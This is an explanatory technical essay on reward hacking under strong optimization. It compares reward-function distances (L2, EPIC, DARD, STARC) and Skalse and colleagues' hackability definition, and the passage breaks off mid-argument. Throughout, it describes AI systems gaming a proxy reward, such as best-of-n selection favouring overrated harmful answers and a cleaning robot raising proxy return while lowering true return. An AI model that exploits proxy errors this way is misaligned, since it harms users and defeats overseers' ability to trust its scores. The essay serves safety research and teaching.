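# Why a small distance between reward functions may not prevent reward hacking under strong optimization

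## Reward functions, proxies and what it means to optimize one

In reinforcement learning, engineers assign a number, called the reward, to each thing a computer system does, and adjust the system to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. The true reward is the function that would express what the engineers want, and it is usually unknown. Engineers can rarely write a rule that captures everything they care about, so they train the system to maximize a substitute, the proxy reward, which they write by hand or fit to human judgements. Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high proxy reward but does badly by the true one. Several research groups have proposed distances between reward functions, partly in the hope that a proxy close to the true reward is safe to optimize. Whether it is safe depends on which distance one uses and how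 strongly one optimizes the proxy.

Suppose a company uses human graders' verdicts to train a reward model, a neural network that scores a chatbot's answers. On a test set of the chatbot's answers, the reward model and the graders agree 99 percent of the time. The company then trains the chatbot hard to maximize the reward model's score. How much does the 99 percent agreement guarantee about the trained chatbot's answers?

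A good test result is by itself weak evidence about what optimizing a reward function will produce. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a test set only checks a reward function on the kind of data it contains, and that optimizing the reward function necessarily changes the data. After training, the chatbot gives different answers from the ones the graders checked, and it gives them because they score well. The company could finish the training and have graders mark the result, but that is expensive, and if the result is bad it is hard to tell whether the reward model or the training procedure was at fault. This is why a distance computed directly from the two reward functions is appealing.

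Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested this case experimentally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human grading costs too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human graders. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller proxies, and then optimized against the proxies. As optimization continued, the score from the large model rose at first and later fell.

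### Return as a dot product

The standard mathematical model of a system that acts in steps is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, and the return of the sequence is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The expected return J(π) of a policy π is the average return over the sequences it might produce. Ranking every policy by J gives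 the policy ordering of the reward function.

Chatbot training is a very simple instance. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the reward model scores the response.

Expected return looks like a complicated function of behaviour, since an early action alters which states come up later. Visit counts (also called the occupancy measure) take the complication out. The visit count of a policy for state s and action a is the discounted expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state:

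η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Expected return adds up discounted expected rewards over time. If one groups the terms of that sum by state and action instead of by time step, each R(s, a) appears multiplied by exactly η(s, a). So

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · η(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

which is the dot product of two lists of numbers. The visit counts depend on the policy and the environment and have nothing to do with the reward. The reward then enters linearly.

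The environment limits which states a policy can reach and how often, so not every list of visit counts is achievable. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the achievable lists for a finite process as a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape, often in many dimensions. Each corner is the list produced by a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. With two states and two actions, for example, a list has four entries, but the achievable lists fill only a two-dimensional region. Each reward function is linear on the polytope, so finding the best policy is a linear programming problem.

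A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. A proxy that differs slightly in direction from the true reward can therefore reach its maximum at a different corner, which may be far from the one that maximizes the true reward.

The smallest possible example has one state and two actions. Suppose a chatbot answers the same question repeatedly, each time either briefly or at length, with γ = 0.9. The visit counts always total 10. If the chatbot answers briefly with probability p, the counts are 10p for brief answers and 10(1 − p) for long ones, so the polytope is a line segment. Suppose also that the true reward is 1 for a brief answer and 0.9 for a long one, and that the proxy swaps these values.

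| Policy | Visit counts (brief, long) | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brief | (10, 0) | 10 | 9 |
| Half and half | (5, 5) | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Always long | (0, 10) | 9 | 10 |

The proxy differs from the true reward by only 0.1 on each action, but the policy that maximizes it is the worst one available under the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) would call this pair of reward functions hackable, because a change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

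### Changes that leave the policy ordering alone

Many differences between two reward functions do not affect behaviour. Adding 5 to both rewards in the example adds 50 to the return of every policy, so their ranking does not change. A useful distance has to ignore such differences, so it is important to identify them exactly.

Potential shaping is the least obvious of them. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and replaces the reward by

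R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Engineers add shaping rewards to encourage progress, for instance by giving states near a goal a high potential. Along any sequence of states, the potential that the system gains on entering a state cancels against the potential it loses on leaving it, one step later and with matching discounts. Only the first term survives: the return changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Since the policy has no influence on the starting state, the expected return of every policy shifts by the same amount. Adding a constant c to all rewards is a special case, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

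Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential-based shaping and traced some well-known bugs in shaping procedures to bonuses that were not potential-based. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except positive rescaling may change which policy is optimal.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. It stretches all returns and reorders none.

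The remaining kind of change redistributes reward over next states without changing any action's expected reward. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for reaching either state has the same expectation as a reward of 2 for the first and 0 for the second, so replacing one with the other changes no policy's expected return. This equivalence holds only for the given transition probabilities. If the first state came up 90 percent of the time, the unequal rewards would average 1.8, while the equal rewards would still average 1. Rewards on transitions that never occur can take any value without affecting expected return.

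Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions have the same policy ordering in a given environment if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over next states turns the first into the second. Sharing a policy ordering is a stronger condition than sharing the optimal policies, because two reward functions can have the same optimal policies and still rank the others differently. Comparing the full ordering is safer when a system never quite reaches the optimum, as is usual in practice.

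### Why the obvious distance misleads

The most familiar way to compare two lists of numbers is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between matching entries. As Skalse and colleagues note in *STARC*, this distance doesn't reliably show whether two reward functions order policies the same way. Doubling a reward function leaves its policy ordering unchanged, but the L2 distance between the original and its double can be arbitrarily large. If the rewards are tiny, a reward function can also be arbitrarily close to its negative, which has the opposite ordering unless the reward is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same return.

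The chatbot example shows both faults. The L2 distance from the true reward (1, 0.9) is 1.35 to its own double but only 0.14 to the proxy (0.9, 1). The harmless rescaling is therefore more than nine times as far away as the proxy, which ranks every policy backwards. The true reward and the proxy share a large constant part that doesn't affect behaviour. Subtracting 0.95 from every reward removes it without changing any ordering, and the true reward becomes (0.05, −0.05), the exact negative of the proxy's (−0.05, 0.05).

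Skalse and Abate criticize a 2023 analysis by Hong and colleagues for using L2 distance to measure how close two reward functions are. The analysis studied how errors in a model of human behaviour carry over to the learned reward. Distances designed for comparing reward functions, such as EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) and STARC (STAndardised Reward Comparison), first remove differences that don't change the ordering of policies, then measure what remains.

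### Regret

Regret measures the harm as the return lost by using policy π₂ instead of π₁. It equals J(π₁) − J(π₂), where J is the expected return under the true reward. In the example, switching from always brief to always long has a regret of 1.

The raw loss means little, since doubling the reward function doubles it. Researchers therefore often divide it by the range, the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies. Scaling multiplies the loss and the range by the same factor, and shaping changes neither, so the ratio is the same for all reward functions with the same ordering of policies. In the example, the range is 10 − 9 = 1, so the regret is 100 percent, even though the chatbot keeps nine tenths of the best possible return. The 100 percent means only that no policy is worse, which can be true whether or not the worst policy is a disaster.

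### Optimization pressure

So far we have considered only the policy that maximizes the proxy, but real training usually stops short of it. Optimization pressure is how far a training or search procedure pushes the policy towards the proxy's maximum. Engineers commonly adjust it in three ways.

Optimization pressure can also be limited by penalizing the policy for moving away from a reference policy, typically the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is usually proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the new policy makes an answer than the reference policy does. The divergence is zero when the two policies coincide, and it is measured in nats. A weaker penalty means more pressure. In the two-action example, suppose the reference policy answers briefly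 half the time and the penalty at each step is α times the divergence. With α = 1, the best policy for the penalized proxy answers briefly 47.5 percent of the time and has a true return of 9.48. With α = 0.1, it answers briefly 27 percent of the time and has a true return of 9.27, and with α = 0.01 it almost never answers briefly. True return falls throughout because the policy can only move along a line here; in larger problems it can rise first. Karwowski and colleagues vary the pressure in much the same way, using a bonus for random behaviour, which amounts to a penalty for leaving a policy that picks all actions equally often. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) instead maximize the proxy subject to a cap K on the divergence, so a larger K allows more pressure.

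A second method, best-of-n selection, leaves the policy unchanged. The reference policy produces n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. Increasing n increases the optimization pressure. The resulting divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 nats for 4 samples, 6 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

The company's 99 percent is easy to illustrate numerically with best-of-n. Suppose 59 percent of the untrained chatbot's answers are poor (true reward 0), 40 percent are good (true reward 1), and 1 percent are harmful answers that the reward model overrates (true reward −1, proxy reward 2). The proxy reward equals the true reward for the other 99 percent.

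| Samples per prompt | Harmful share of selected answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 6% | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.63 | −0.27 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Every row uses the same reward model, with the same accuracy on the untrained chatbot's answers. The figures are invented, and optimizing a proxy whose rare errors fell on low-scoring answers would have done no harm.

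The remaining way to control optimization pressure is the length of training. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced, so the changes build up. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Stopping early keeps the pressure low. In their experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect on the large model's score as stopping early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

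KL divergence is a good measure of optimization pressure within one method but a poor one across methods, and Gao and colleagues advise against using it as a common scale for all three. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect. Some changes to a policy also add divergence without changing either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

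### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, in its original formulation, is that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this version. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. FORRT's open scholarship glossary, in its entry *Goodhart's Law*, credits that version to a 1997 article by Strathern on audit in British universities.

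Karwowski and colleagues illustrate Goodhart's law with exams. Marks correlate with knowledge until students with enough at stake start to cheat, which raises their marks without teaching them anything. Applied to a proxy reward, the law predicts that true return will rise for a while as optimization pressure increases, then fall past some point. The Goodhart drop is the loss in true return from the peak onwards.

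## The case that a small distance limits the harm

In the two-answer chatbot example, the proxy was only 0.14 from the true reward in L2 distance, yet it ranked every policy backwards. A defender of reward distances can reply that this discredits only L2 distance. A theorem limits the harm if the distance ignores exactly those differences that cannot affect behaviour and measures the rest relative to how much the choice of policy matters in the environment. The true return lost to optimization, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, is then at most a fixed multiple of the distance. This holds for any optimization method and any amount of training. Unlike a test set, the theorem covers every policy, so optimization cannot reach one where the bound fails.

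### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed EPIC, a way to compare two reward functions without training a policy. The usual method was to train a policy on the learned reward and observe its behavior, which can fail to reveal a bad reward function. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The trained policy goes to A, just as the user wants, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A is out of reach after deployment, the policy goes to C, the state the user likes least.

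EPIC starts by replacing each reward function with a canonical version from which potential shaping has gone:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The average E is over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently from distributions that the user of the method picks. To see why the shaping disappears, suppose the potential of s rises by 1. The reward for the transition out of s and the average reward for leaving s both fall by 1, and the formula subtracts the second from the first, so the changes cancel. The second term cancels a higher potential at s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant shift. The chatbot example has only one state, so the formula just subtracts the average reward of 0.95.

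EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the canonical rewards, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation. Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so a reward function and its double are at distance 0. Perfectly opposed rewards, such as the chatbot's true reward and its proxy, have a correlation of −1 and a distance of 1, the maximum. EPIC therefore correctly places the true reward closer to its double than to the proxy.

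EPIC computes the correlation over transitions drawn from a coverage distribution, which might, for instance, come from running a policy that acts at random. The distance calculation does not use the environment's transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues designed it this way because the environment may change between training and deployment. In one of their small grid examples, two reward functions called Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. When the floor is slippery, the optimal policies differ, because the best policy under Cliff stays further from a heavily penalized drop. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27 in both cases.

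The main theorem concerns a finite environment, a true reward R, and the policies that are optimal for the true reward and for the proxy. The true return lost by following the proxy's optimal policy is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward, a root-mean-square average over the coverage distribution. K measures how well the coverage distribution anticipates the two optimal policies. If one of them makes some transition, at some time step, 50 times as often as that transition comes up in the coverage data, K is at least 50. The bound holds for any transition probabilities that meet this condition, including those of an environment nobody has built yet.

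Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in PointMaze, a simulation in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They trained reward models with four methods, measured each model's distance from the true reward, then trained new policies on each. They also tried a maze with the wall moved. The table gives some of their results, with returns averaged over nine training runs.

| Reward function | EPIC distance, random policy's data | EPIC distance, expert's data | EPIC distance, mixed data | True return | True return, wall moved |
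|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial imitation, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial imitation, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

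For the four learned rewards, the EPIC distance predicts the outcome well. Two of these rewards come from adversarial methods, which learn a reward and an imitating policy together. The policies learned with these rewards did fine, with true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards did terribly. The EPIC distances gave clear warning of this failure, which the original policies' performance would not have revealed.

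Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one state, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Random exploration rarely reaches that state and the expert almost never does, so on their data Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any learned model. Yet a policy trained on Mirage does about as badly as one trained on the worst learned model. The theorem still holds, because K (or its counterpart for continuous spaces) becomes very large when a policy goes to a state almost absent from the coverage data. But the distance of 0.017 alone would badly mislead a reader. Mixing the random and expert data raised it to 0.397, and Gleave and colleagues recommend coverage distributions that spread broadly over plausible transitions. That advice is sensible, but following it requires some idea of which states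 the optimized policy might visit.

### Keeping to possible transitions

Computing EPIC's canonical form requires the reward for moving from any state to any other, even if that move is impossible. This is harmless for a reward function written as a formula, but a learned reward function is trained only on real transitions, so its value for an impossible one, such as a household robot teleporting across the room, is arbitrary. To address this, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) proposed a variant called DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. DARD keeps EPIC's structure but uses a model of the environment to generate the next states, so nearly all the transitions it evaluates are close to ones that could occur.

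The difference shows up in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. A reward model fitted by regression led to an average return of 82.3, and one fitted to preferences led to only 32.8. On data from a random policy, EPIC put the preference model slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the regression model). DARD ordered them correctly, with distances of 0.050 for the regression model and 0.064 for the preference model. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when time steps are short and the reward is smooth, because nearby transitions then have almost the same reward and noise in the reward model dominates the comparison.

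DARD has no regret bound, so Skalse and colleagues worry that some pairs of reward functions at a modest DARD distance could have unlimited regret. They also show that impossible transitions can still influence DARD a little, so two reward functions with the same policy ordering can be a positive distance apart. DARD is therefore evidence that a distance can predict outcomes, but it doesn't limit the harm when the prediction fails.

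### STARC

STARC is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed around the guarantee. Every member works in three steps.

The canonicalisation step removes potential shaping and also redistribution over next states, which EPIC and DARD leave in. One way to do this is to fix any policy, write V(s) for the expected return from state s under that policy, and compute

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

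where the average is over the next states S′ that the environment actually produces after action a in state s. Skalse and colleagues call this Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. The result says how much better or worse the action is than the fixed policy's usual behaviour in that state. For the two-answer chatbot, a policy that answers at random has V = 9.5, so the canonical reward of a brief answer is 1 − 9.5 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 0.05, and that of a long answer is −0.05.

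The normalisation step divides the canonical reward by its size, measured with any norm, which removes positive scaling. A trivial reward is already zero after canonicalisation and stays zero. The final step measures the distance between the two results, again with any norm. If both steps use the L2 norm, distances range from 0 to 2. The chatbot's true reward is at distance 0 from its double and 2 from the proxy. In general, the distance between two reward functions is 0 exactly when they have the same policy ordering.

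The 99 percent accurate reward model from the best-of-n example scored harmful answers at 2 instead of −1 and the rest correctly. If each kind of answer counts as one action, its STARC distance from the true reward is 1.73 out of a possible 2. Harmful answers made up only 1 percent of the test data, but the distance does not give them less weight for being rare, since a policy could choose to give only harmful answers.

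Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for any true reward R₁ and proxy R₂, and any two policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The left-hand side is the regret of moving from π₁ to π₂, and the bracket is the range of the true return. The constant may depend on the environment and the choice of norms, but not on the rewards or the policies. The STARC paper proves that every STARC distance is sound.

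The result is strong because its condition on the policies is very weak, requiring only that π₂'s proxy return be at least as high as π₁'s. EPIC's theorem compares two optimal policies, which real training seldom reaches, whereas soundness applies wherever a training run stops, as long as the proxy return is no lower than at the start. Soundness also limits the Goodhart drop. If π₁ is the policy at the peak of the true return and π₂ is any later policy with a higher proxy return, the true return falls from π₁ to π₂ by at most U times the distance, as a share of the range.

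If two reward functions differ by at most δ on every transition, then a policy's returns under them differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), because discounted visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ). If the true and proxy returns of every policy differ by at most B, and π₂ has a higher proxy return than π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the true return by at most 2B. This is because the proxy return can be at most B too low for π₁ and B too high for π₂. Skalse and colleagues apply this bound to the normalised rewards. They then multiply by the size of the canonical true reward to return to the original units, and show that this size is at most a constant times the range of the true return.

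Soundness alone would be easy to achieve with a distance that was needlessly large for most pairs. Skalse and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, completeness: there must be a positive constant L such that, for any R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies satisfies J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

STARC distances are complete as well as sound. Completeness means that any positive distance makes some loss possible, and a large distance makes a large loss possible. It also requires the distance between two trivial rewards to be 0.

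Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. The worst possible regret, as a share of the range, is at least L times the first distance and at most U times the second, so the first is at most U/L times the second. Swapping the two distances gives a similar bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that one should not expect to improve substantially on their distance, though their experiments show that constant factors can matter a good deal in practice.

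### Why EPIC is not sound in this sense

EPIC has a regret bound, but Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment. Both results hold because the bounds scale with different quantities. EPIC's bound is proportional to ‖R‖₂, the size of the reward function, while soundness requires a bound proportional to the range of returns that policies can achieve. That range can be very small even when the reward function is very large.

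A small extension of the chatbot example illustrates this. After centring, the true reward is 0.05 for a brief answer and −0.05 for a long one, and the proxy reverses these values. After each answer the environment tosses a fair coin, and the next state is heads or tails. Both reward functions also add a bonus for heads and subtract the same amount for tails. The chatbot can't influence the coin, so these terms don't change any policy's expected return, and the policy that is best under the proxy is still the worst under the true reward. With γ = 0.9, a starting state chosen by coin toss and uniform coverage, the results are as follows.

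| Coin bonus | EPIC distance | Size of the true reward | EPIC's bound on the loss | Actual loss | Range of true return | STARC distance (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 10 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 100 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

As the shared bonus grows, the two reward functions become almost perfectly correlated and the EPIC distance goes to zero. EPIC's bound holds in every row but is never useful, because it is always at least 1 and no policy could lose more than 1. VAL averages over the coin before the comparison, which removes the bonus, so the STARC distance between the two rewards is as large as it can be.

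In EPIC's defence, it compares rewards across all environments with the given states and actions, whereas STARC compares them in one. If the chatbot could influence the coin, the bonus would dominate its behaviour under both rewards, and an EPIC distance near zero would be right. The case for a guarantee should rest on STARC when someone is about to optimize a proxy in a known environment. If they expect the environment to change, they would have to compute the STARC distance again in the new one, since a small distance in the training environment is little evidence about the distance there.

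EPIC is not complete either. Suppose a reward function rewards only one action in one state, giving 1 if the action leads to the first of two states and 0.01 if it leads to the second. Another reward function swaps these amounts. The action has a positive expected reward under both functions in every environment, so both order all policies in the same way, yet their EPIC distance is positive. Gleave and colleagues had themselves pointed out that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. They argued that no distance could give one in arbitrary environments, because all policies may do equally well under any rewards if actions have no effect on what happens.

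### The angle between two rewards

A sound distance is possible because of the geometry of visit counts. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, a reward on transitions is a list of 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 numbers, but the polytope of achievable visit counts extends in only 32 × 3 = 96 independent directions. A policy's return is the dot product of the reward function and the policy's visit counts, so the part of the reward function perpendicular to all 96 directions adds the same amount to every policy's return and has no effect on behaviour. Shaping and redistribution change only this part. Once both reward functions are projected onto the 96 directions and their lengths are ignored, they can differ only by the angle between them. Every STARC distance equals this angle up to constant factors.

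Let the angle be θ, no more than 90 degrees, and consider a move from one policy to another that the proxy does not mind. The worst such move runs along a direction in which the proxy return is constant, and there the true return falls by the length of the move, times the length of the projected true reward, times sin θ. No move can be longer than the polytope. The range of the true return, meanwhile, is at least the length of the projected reward times the polytope's narrowest width. Dividing one by the other gives

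loss as a share of the range ≤ (longest extent / narrowest width) · sin θ.

If the polytope is ten times as long as it is narrow, an angle of one degree limits the loss to 17 percent of the range. Completeness follows from the same geometry. The polytope contains a small ball, and moving straight across the ball in a direction that keeps the proxy return constant changes the true return in proportion to sin θ.

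In the polytope picture, a slight change in the direction of a reward function can move its maximum to a faraway corner, and the resulting behaviour may look completely different. But such a small rotation can change which corner is optimal only if the two corners have nearly the same return under both rewards, so a user who cares only about the true return loses little.

### How well the distances predict regret

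Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of comparing reward functions in small random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. Random reward functions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so to get a spread of distances they also took 16 steps along the line between the two rewards in each pair. This gave 49,152 pairs. For each pair, they computed the regret of using either reward's optimal policy in place of the other's, as a share of the range, and averaged the two. They then measured how well each distance correlated with this average. The table shows each method's correlation when both steps use plain L2 norms, as EPIC and DARD originally did, and when they use the norms that worked best for that method.

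| Canonicalisation | Correlation with L2 norms | Correlation with the best norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| STARC (VAL) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

STARC does clearly better when all the methods use the same norms. Its VAL canonicalisation beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations of norms. But STARC's lead over DARD nearly disappears when each method uses its best norms, and the highest correlation, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that removes only shaping and so falls outside the STARC family. A bad choice of norms can make a distance much less accurate. With one combination, the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation fell to 0.052. Leaving out the normalisation step also lowered VAL's correlation from 0.856 to 0.146.

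These figures are good evidence that the distances track regret in typical cases, but weaker evidence for the guarantee, which concerns the worst case. The reward pairs came from random draws and interpolation between them, and the proxies were not chosen to have errors where an optimizer would find them. The experiments also measured regret only for optimal policies, whereas the theorem covers every pair of policies. Even with a correlation of 0.87, individual reward pairs can have a small distance and a substantial loss, within the limit set by the constant U.

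A second experiment used Reacher, where the states and actions are continuous and Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. They compared the true reward with four others, using VAL and L2 norms.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The true reward with random potential shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
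| The negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their sizes are wrong. The shaped reward is equivalent to the true one, so its real distance is 0, and the real distance to the negative is 2. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase it, and they note that this need not matter for ranking reward functions. It matters a great deal for limiting the harm, because the bound multiplies the distance by a constant and so depends on its size. The estimate of 0.90 for the shaped reward corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees between two rewards that actually point the same way. At least in this experiment, an engineer with a perfect proxy would have had no useful guarantee.

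### Limits of the position

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues give a method for continuous environments but leave extending the proofs to future work. STARC distances also depend on the transition probabilities, which are often unknown. VAL weakens this requirement because it needs only sampled transitions, which anyone who can run reinforcement learning can collect.

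Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, address the problem of computing reward distances from samples that cover few transitions. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions if some action could lead from any cell to any other, but a system that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The rewards for the rest may be undefined, which would make EPIC's averages inaccurate. Their distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds further averages to the canonical form to handle incomplete data. They report that under SRRD, rewards from the same agent are more similar, and rewards from different agents less similar, than under earlier distances. This helps to tell agents apart, but it doesn't show that a small distance limits regret.

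They also object that STARC takes too much computation. Comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid the computation needed for training, but VAL requires the value function of some policy, which in a large environment means training a neural network. The objection has some force, but the policy in VAL stays fixed and can be as simple as acting at random, so VAL doesn't require searching for good behaviour or running anything risky in a hospital or a car.

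The unknown size of the constant U is a more serious gap. The soundness proof shows only that U exists, and U can grow with the size of the environment. In the 99 percent example, counting 100 separate answers (59 poor, 40 good and 1 harmful) instead of three kinds lowers the STARC distance from 1.73 to 0.58, although the proxy still gives the worst answer the highest reward. A distance therefore can't be judged small until U is known for the particular environment and norms.

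Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of regret is strong, and that more proxies might pass a weaker criterion. Since STARC is complete, a proxy can fail the test because of policies that no realistic training run would produce.

Finally, computing any of these distances requires the true reward function, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely available for direct comparison outside benchmarks. As a partial solution, they suggest carefully fitting a stand-in to a large set of human data and comparing cheaper reward models with it. Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, a model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. This approach still requires a bound on the stand-in's distance from the true reward.

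## The case that nearly every proxy can be hacked

The STARC bound limits how much true return a system can lose while its proxy return goes up. A designer might want a stricter guarantee that the system never loses true return when its proxy return goes up. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* shows that almost no proxies meet this standard. Joar Skalse is the first author of both this paper and the STARC paper, and the two results are mathematically compatible. People dispute how much the stricter standard matters.

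### Hackable pairs

Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Suppose R₁ is the true reward and R₂ is the proxy. The proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π′ in Π to another policy π in Π raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no switch does this, the proxy is unhackable. The two reward functions may still differ over ties, so that two policies have equal returns under one and unequal returns under the other.

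The definition doesn't depend on the training method, because Skalse and colleagues treat optimization as any search that produces a sequence of policies and tends to move towards higher proxy return. They keep it this general because researchers understand reinforcement learning with neural networks poorly. Results vary from run to run, and better tuning can produce entirely new behaviour. In one case they cite, a simulated running robot learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier versions by so much that it broke the simulator.

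Their running example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. A reward function gives each room a value, and the return is the total value of the rooms cleaned. The table lists the values in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen. The STARC distance uses L2 norms and treats each of the eight choices as one action.

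| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Choices in opposite order | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No | None | 0.61 |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Yes | Attic only; bedroom and kitchen | 0.92 |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No | None | 0.26 |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Yes | Kitchen only; attic and bedroom | 0.43 |

A robot that maximizes [1, 1, 0] may leave the kitchen dirty, but it never raises its proxy return by lowering its true return. If the designer leaves out the bedroom as well, cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy return than cleaning the other two rooms, although its true return is half as large. Treating the rooms as equally valuable causes no misordering when the kitchen is worth 2, because any two rooms are then worth at least as much as any single room. It does cause misordering when the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen is then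 worth more than the attic and bedroom together.

Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details a designer can safely leave out of this reward, so the designer has to check every pair of choices. The distance between two rewards doesn't reliably show whether the pair is hackable either, at least with only eight policies. The hackable pair, at a distance of 0.43, is closer together than the unhackable pair, at 0.61.

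### Mixing policies

The unhackable rows in the table depend on the robot always making the same choice. Suppose it can choose at random, and cleans everything with probability 1/6 and nothing otherwise. With true reward [1, 1, 1] and proxy [1, 1, 0], this random policy has a true return of 0.5 and a proxy return of 0.33. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to the random policy raises the proxy return and halves the true return, so the pair is hackable when random choices are allowed.

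The same argument works in general. Suppose two reward functions are non-trivial and unhackable on the set of all policies, including non-stationary ones, which can depend on past events as well as the current state.

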